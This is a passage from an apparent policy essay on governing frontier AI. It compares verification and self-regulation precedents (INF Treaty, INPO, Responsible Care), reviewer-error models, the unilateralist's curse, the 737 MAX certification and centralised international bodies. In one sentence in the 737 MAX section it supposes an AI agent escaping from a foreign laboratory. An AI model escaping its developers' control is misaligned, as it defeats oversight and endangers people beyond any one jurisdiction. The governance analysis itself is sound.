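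King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that factories reported to the US federal government from 1987 to 1996. Members tended to pollute more for their size and type of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. Some probably joined to share the programme's good name without making the improvements it required. The industry's trade association later required independent certification.

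Peer inspection, the insurance links and the regulator probably explain much of the difference, but a comparison of two industries can't separate their effects. The nuclear operators were a few dozen utilities running similar plants, while the chemical association had many more members making thousands of products. The government also tightened its own nuclear rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO can't account for all the improvement in safety. Rees described how INPO worked from the inside, while King and Lenox measured routine pollution, which is a poor guide to how well companies prevent disasters like Bhopal.

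Most of the utilities were also regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by helping one in Ohio run its reactor better. AI developers lack this protection. One that shares a safety technique, or waits while a rival repairs a fault, may be helping a company that is trying to take its customers.

### What it took to verify the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows what verification can require between hostile rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987 and agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

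Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors visited to check the numbers. Other inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also make up to 185 surprise visits to declared sites over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The inspectors named a site only after arriving in the country, and their hosts then had nine hours to take them there.

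The INF Treaty's complete ban was easier to verify than a limit would have been, because any banned missile found after the deadline was a violation. The difficult case was a Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one. Up to thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory and could measure and X-ray what came out. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah. Verification was most intrusive where a permitted product resembled a banned one. AI chips would raise this problem almost everywhere because they have many harmless uses.

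Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and no third party could settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials had also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

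### Whether AI developers meet these conditions

The agreements that worked share several features that Responsible Care lacked in its early years.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | INPO | INF Treaty | Early Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can see a breach | Mostly, from production and trade figures | Yes, through peer inspection | Yes, while inspections lasted | Hardly, since members assessed themselves |
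| A breach costs the offender something | Loss of trade | Higher premiums, embarrassment, possible closure | The rival rearms | Very little |
| Punishing suits the punisher | Yes, it protects members' industries | Yes, it protects every other plant | Yes, it restores the military balance | No |
| The actors that matter take part | Almost every country | Every nuclear utility | Both superpowers, but not China | Only the association's members |

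These are a few well-known cases, not a representative sample, so the table is better for finding weaknesses in an AI agreement than for predicting whether one would succeed.

Embedded evaluators could let developers see one another's breaches, but at present a breach would do the offender little harm beyond damaging its reputation. Other developers could strengthen the penalty by withholding something the offender needs. Google, for example, rents computing power to other AI companies and could refuse to rent it to offenders. A group of developers could also share information about security flaws only with companies that kept to their limits.

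The Montreal ban was credible because it also protected members' business, and a threat by Google to stop renting chips to a rival would be credible for the same reason. That self-interest would also make the threat dangerous, because a company that gains by punishing a competitor has a reason to find it guilty. The evaluators, or another body with no stake in the result, would therefore have to decide whether a breach had occurred. Even then, the agreement would probably need legal permission, because competitors that agree to cut off a rival may break antitrust law.

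Developers could also copy the nuclear operators' shared liability. If each had to help pay for an accident at any of them, all would have a reason to inspect the others and press for repairs. Together they might not be able to pay for the worst disasters, but a rival's carelessness would still be expensive for them, which it often isn't now. A careless company, or one that expected to pay for the others' mistakes, could refuse to join unless the law required it to.

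Barrett's model fits harms such as fraud, which each careful developer reduces a little. The incentives change if a single careless developer could cause a disaster for everyone. Suppose restraint still lowers a developer's payoff by 10, but each of ten developers gains 40 only if all of them hold back. Each then gets 30, and any that left would get nothing, so full cooperation is stable without penalties. But one developer that doesn't believe in the danger can wreck the agreement, much as one person did in each of Barrett and Dannenberg's two failed groups.

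A legislature could bring in a developer that hasn't joined the companies' own institute by making membership a condition of operating. It could leave inspections to the institute, as the government partly did with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and keep the power to shut down a company that ignored the institute's warnings. American AI developers currently have no regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Like nuclear plant operators, they are few and share the blame for one another's accidents, but fierce competition and weak penalties make them more like the chemical companies of the 1990s.

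### Whether states meet them

Unlike members of a treaty among many countries, the United States and China could not leave it to others to punish a breach of an agreement between the two of them. Each could respond to a breach by resuming its own AI training, and that threat is credible because a country that thinks its rival is racing usually wants to race too. Each government could also bind its own companies by law, which would solve most of the problem of getting them to join.

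Restricting chip sales could encourage countries to join an AI treaty, as trade restrictions did for the Montreal Protocol. Members could agree to sell advanced chips only to one another, and it would be in their own interest to keep them from outsiders. But a restriction encourages a country to join only if joining would end it. American export controls would give China that incentive if Washington offered to relax them in return for verified limits on AI. If China expects the controls to continue whatever it does, they only give it another reason to make its own chips, and the more it can make, the less it would gain from joining.

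Countries can also coordinate through a technical standard that becomes more valuable as more of them adopt it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a treaty that reduced oil pollution by setting standards for tankers. A tanker that many ports won't admit is worth little, so each port that enforces the standard gives shipowners more reason to meet it. Countries with large markets could likewise admit only AI models that had passed the same safety tests. This requirement could spread without a world regulator, but it wouldn't cover models that a company or an army used only internally.

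Getting the two governments to comply would be harder than getting them to join. Inspectors could count chips and watch large data centres much as they once watched missile factories. But they would also have to know what the chips were doing, and neither government wants to reveal its training methods. Inspectors might be able to check a few agreed facts, such as how much computing power a training run used, without copying the model or the data. Engineers would have to build and test tools for these checks before either country could rely on them.

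The INF Treaty let a country withdraw with six months' notice, which was tolerable because a few new missiles wouldn't have destroyed the other side's ability to retaliate. In AI, six months could be a large lead, especially if the country had prepared in secret and was using its models to help build their successors. An AI treaty might therefore need inspections that continued during the notice period, and limits low enough that neither side could gain a decisive advantage before the other caught up.

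## The mistakes made by one gatekeeper and by many

An agreement or a law can settle which companies must obey, but someone still has to judge whether a particular model is safe enough to release. Even honest and competent people will sometimes block a useful model or approve a harmful one, and how often each mistake happens depends partly on how many people have to agree.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining fallible judgements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one reviewer's approval is enough, so another reviewer can still approve a project that one has rejected.

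If two reviewers each pass a project with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, both pass it with probability p². Both reject it with probability (1 − p)², so at least one passes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If each reviewer passes 80% of good projects and 10% of harmful ones, requiring both approvals lets through 64% of the good projects and 1% of the harmful ones. If one approval is enough, 96% of the good projects and 19% of the harmful ones get through.

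Which rule is better depends on how much damage a mistake does. In this example, there are 50 good projects, each worth 1, and 50 harmful ones. The last three columns of the table show the net benefit when each harmful project that goes ahead causes damage of 1, 10 or 100.

| Approval needed | Good projects passed | Harmful projects passed | Damage of 1 | Damage of 10 | Damage of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
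| Either of two | 96% | 19% | 38.5 | −47.0 | −902.0 |
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% | 35.0 | −10.0 | −460.0 |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% | 43.4 | 30.8 | −95.2 |
| Both of two | 64% | 1% | 31.5 | 27.0 | −18.0 |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% | 25.6 | 25.1 | 20.6 |

With two reviewers, letting either one approve a project is better when mistakes do little harm, and requiring both to approve is better when mistakes do great harm. When a harmful project does a hundred times as much harm as a good one does good, only unanimous approval by three reviewers avoids a net loss, and it rejects almost half of the good projects. A coding assistant that its maker can withdraw if it causes problems probably belongs near the left of the table. A model that anyone can download, and that might help someone make a pandemic virus, belongs at the right or beyond it.

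Reviewers under the two-of-three rule form a committee, a structure that Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added to the comparison in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. They asked how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given that each extra evaluation costs something. In the example, two of three gives the best result at low and moderate stakes, but it needs one more reviewer than the double veto.

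These figures assume that reviewers are equally careful under every rule. Two reviewers might each relax, expecting the other to catch mistakes, and pass 30% of harmful projects instead of 10%. Requiring both to approve would then let 9% through, which is hardly better than the 10% that one careful reviewer would pass.

### When any one of several actors can go ahead

Frontier developers don't need one another's approval to release a model, so they form a polyarchy. Suppose five developers could each release the same harmful model, and each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that none of them releases it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one does is 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

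In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied this problem among people who all want what is best for everyone. Each person makes an unbiased estimate of an initiative's value and acts if the estimate is positive. The person who acts is therefore the most optimistic one, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. If the true value is −1 and a typical error is about 1, one person deciding alone acts about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

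The unilateralist's curse is therefore not an incentive trap, and removing the rewards for rushing wouldn't cure it.

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The case of the American magazine *The Progressive* is harder to judge. In the late 1970s its staff figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the design. Probably only four governments knew the secret, and each had decided to keep it.

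The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one actor can block a decision. If each of the five countries with a veto on the UN Security Council independently approved 80% of good proposals, only 33% would get past all five. A unanimity rule that protects people against a dangerous step would therefore be a poor rule for approving an emergency response to such a step.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The most obvious is for the actors to share what they know before anyone acts. But sharing may itself be the dangerous step if the information explains how to make a weapon. Well-informed people also often still disagree.

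An actor can also raise its own standard of proof. Its decision matters only if everyone else has declined, so it should decide as if it knew that they had. Suppose the true values of initiatives and the errors in people's estimates both typically vary by about 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0. If two people could act, each should do so only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, only above 1. People can apply this rule without communicating, but they would have to know roughly how many others could act, and few reason so precisely.

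Finally, people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, through existing law, a vote, or an honest guess at how a vote would go. If the five developers decided by majority vote, they would release the harmful model less than 1% of the time instead of 41%, and they would still release a good model 94% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

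Who gets to vote matters a great deal. A company that thought frontier AI was too dangerous to build would have no frontier model, so it couldn't take part in a vote among frontier developers. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as a general problem with restricting a vote to those able to act, because cautious people may have chosen not to develop that ability. A vote among developers would probably still stop the most reckless of them, but it could approve a risk that most of the public would reject.

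Deferring to a group can also silence someone who is right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. The second reply is weak, because anyone who can choose the voters afterwards can justify almost any leak.

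Treating warning and acting differently helps more. An engineer who tells a regulator that managers hid a test result hasn't released a dangerous model, and the regulator can check the claim. An institution can therefore require agreement before a dangerous step while letting anyone raise an alarm. Some warnings contain dangerous details, so whistleblowers also need a confidential channel.

### Reviewers who make the same mistake

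Extra vetoes protect much less if the reviewers tend to be wrong together. Suppose that half the time they judge independently, and the other half they all rely on one source of evidence and reach the same verdict. Requiring two approvals then lets through 5.5% of harmful projects instead of 1%. Requiring ten lets through 5%, so the eight additional reviewers add almost no protection, and a second source of evidence would help far more.

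Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse, because five actors who often think alike behave more like one. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead with the harmful project falls from 41% to about 25%. Majority voting also helps less when errors are shared. Bostrom and colleagues expect it to correct biases only if those biases are at least partly independent.

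AI evaluators could easily make the same mistakes, because they may use the same public tests, employ people with the same training, or depend on the developer for information. If two audit firms read the same company-written report on a model, the second may add little protection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing employees carried out some of the FAA's checks on Boeing's work. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this arrangement created conflicts of interest that endangered passengers.

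The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. In 2016 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor readings and the software activating repeatedly, but he didn't pass them on to the agency. In a Boeing simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

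The FAA's own judgement was also a problem. The report describes cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet would have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

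China was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Its regulator did so on 11 March, according to Aviation24.be's *The Boeing 737 MAX aircraft has been grounded since …. (count up timer)*. FlightGlobal remarked that people could still attribute the decision to politics then. On 12 March several European countries grounded the aircraft, followed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. That evening the FAA said its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

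Canada barred the aircraft on 13 March. By then some 40 countries had done so, Miller and Gillies of the Associated Press reported. The FAA followed at three o'clock that afternoon. The FAA (2019) explained in a notice to other regulators a week later that investigators had found new information on 13 March showing similarities between the two crashes.

The regulators that acted earlier didn't have conclusive evidence either. The European agency said it was too early to draw conclusions about the cause, and the British regulator said it lacked enough information from the flight recorder, as The Points Guy noted. Both called their decisions precautionary. The FAA wanted evidence of danger before grounding the aircraft, while the European and British regulators wouldn't let it fly without more evidence of safety. Boeing also had much more influence in the United States than abroad. Rival regulators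 were valuable here mainly because they answered to different publics and the FAA couldn't overrule them.

Having many regulators did little to prevent the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. Foreign regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certification, so they largely shared its mistake, and the aircraft kept flying around the world for more than four months after the first crash. The 40 or so groundings that followed the second crash weren't independent judgements either, since each made it harder for the next regulator to wait. The cautious regulators turned out to be right in this case, but a fair assessment of early groundings would also have to count the false alarms.

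AI regulators would have less power than aviation regulators to protect their own territory. Britain could keep the 737 MAX out of British airspace while Americans went on flying it. A national regulator could not so easily keep out a virus designed with a foreign AI model, or an AI agent that had escaped from a foreign laboratory.

### Whether international AI rules need a centre

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) used the history of treaties and international organisations to compare one global body for AI with many separate ones. The three authors thought a single body would have more political power and make participation more efficient, but would also be slower, more brittle and less able to combine wide membership with strict rules. They thought forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either arrangement. Later events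 support most of these judgements, with some complications.

The strongest argument Cihon and colleagues gave for a central body was its political power. The World Trade Organization, for example, became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. But Cihon and colleagues suspected that this power might really belong to the United States, which supported the organisation. That suspicion now looks well founded, because the United States blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body and left it unable to hear new cases for years from December 2019. A global AI body would probably be similarly weakened if a leading AI power turned against it.

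They were right that participation is harder when governance is spread across many bodies. Environmental policy has hundreds of treaties, some of them overlapping, and poorer countries struggle to send delegates and reports to all the bodies that run them. AI policy has since developed in the same way. By 2026 it had a partnership hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a series of summits, a Council of Europe treaty, and a UN scientific panel with a separate UN dialogue. A small charity probably can't follow all of these, though large companies can.

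Creating a central body takes time, especially with many members. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. A later round of trade talks, which began in 1986 with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. By contrast, the voluntary White House accord came 17 days after Amodei called for pacing.

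Cihon and colleagues call a body "brittle" if it is stable until circumstances change and then can't adapt. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. A single body also gives lobbyists one target, though powerful companies may be best able to send people to many forums. Members can reduce these risks by making rules expire unless renewed and by agreeing in advance to renegotiate at fixed intervals.

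The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change shows how difficult it is to combine wide membership with demanding terms. Its negotiators kept legal obligations few so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States later left, rejoined and left again, while every other member kept the weaker terms. AI rules have followed the same pattern. The undemanding White House accord has wide support, while a stricter European law covers only one market.

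Forum shopping means choosing the body most likely to give the desired answer. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade conference to a specialised UN agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the objections of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines got a ban the same way, by leaving a slow forum and creating a new one.

The reviewer model shows why forum shopping is dangerous for safety approvals. There is a 41% chance that at least one of the five developers misjudges the harmful model as safe. A single regulator that wrongly approves 10% of harmful models reduces the chance of release to about 4%. If developers can instead apply to five equally careful regulators in turn until one approves, the chance is about 17%.

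The Montreal Protocol shows the risk that separate treaties will conflict. It encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and countries took decades to agree on an amendment that resolved the conflict. Separate bodies can also merge, as a patchwork of trade agreements did when it became the World Trade Organization, but that took nearly half a century. If AI continues to advance at close to its recent speed, relying on its rules to merge by themselves is risky.

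Cihon and colleagues didn't recommend a central body in 2020, because a badly designed one might be worse than none and could block a better one. They expected fragmentation to continue and wanted someone to monitor whether the separate bodies contradicted one another, worked together and filled the gaps between them. By late 2026 there was some cooperation, such as the US–China talks, but no international body could stop a dangerous training run, which was a serious gap. That gap supports a central body with a narrow job more than one responsible for AI as a whole. Cihon and colleagues had themselves raised the option of a body limited to a few connected high-risk issues.

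### Dividing the work between one veto and rival overseers

A single veto is most useful for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. It has to cover every developer, or the most optimistic one will go ahead. With one regulator, the harmful model in the example has about a 4% chance of release. Requiring approval from a second regulator, with its own evidence, would cut that chance to 0.4%, but the two would also block 36% of good models. Blocking that many good models is reasonable only for the few decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic.

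Appeals can undo this protection. If a developer can take a refusal to a court that judges the model's safety afresh, approval by either the regulator or the court is enough, so the system becomes a polyarchy again. In the original example, such an appeal would raise the approval rate for harmful projects from 10% to 19%. For irreversible steps, a court should therefore check only whether the regulator acted lawfully and considered the evidence, and send the case back if it didn't.

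It is better to have several rival overseers watch for danger than a single one, because a false alarm usually leads only to an investigation. If five bodies independently watch a developer, and each spots 80% of dangerous steps, at least one will spot almost all of them. But if each also raises an alarm over 10% of safe steps, 41% of safe steps will set off at least one false alarm. It is therefore sensible to let any one of the five halt the developer for a few days, but not permanently.

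The five could then vote on whether to continue the halt. Under majority rule, 94% of dangerous steps would stay halted, along with about 1% of safe ones. If two votes were enough to continue it, the figures would be 99% and 8%, which is probably better where the potential damage is very large. Repeatedly requiring every overseer's consent would cause too many mistaken halts. For example, if each of the three bodies in Buterin's proposed chip lock wrongly refused just 1% of its weekly signatures, the chance of at least one mistaken halt within a year would be 79%.

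Testing also benefits from competition between evaluators, provided that they don't all depend on the same evidence. Each team could design its own tests, examine the model directly and record its conclusions before seeing anyone else's. A developer's employees can help evaluators understand a system, but they shouldn't decide which concerns reach the regulator, as Boeing employees sometimes did.

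Separate states and professional bodies can keep setting most of the rules for recoverable harms, where one body's mistake does limited damage. They could save time by accepting one another's test results, but a body that never repeats any of the others' tests will accept their errors too.

Aviation has a rough version of this mixture. One authority certifies an aircraft, and any other authority can keep that aircraft out of its own airspace. The United States has begun to build only part of this for AI. It has state audit laws and some embedded evaluators, but no agency with a general power to refuse permission for a dangerous model.
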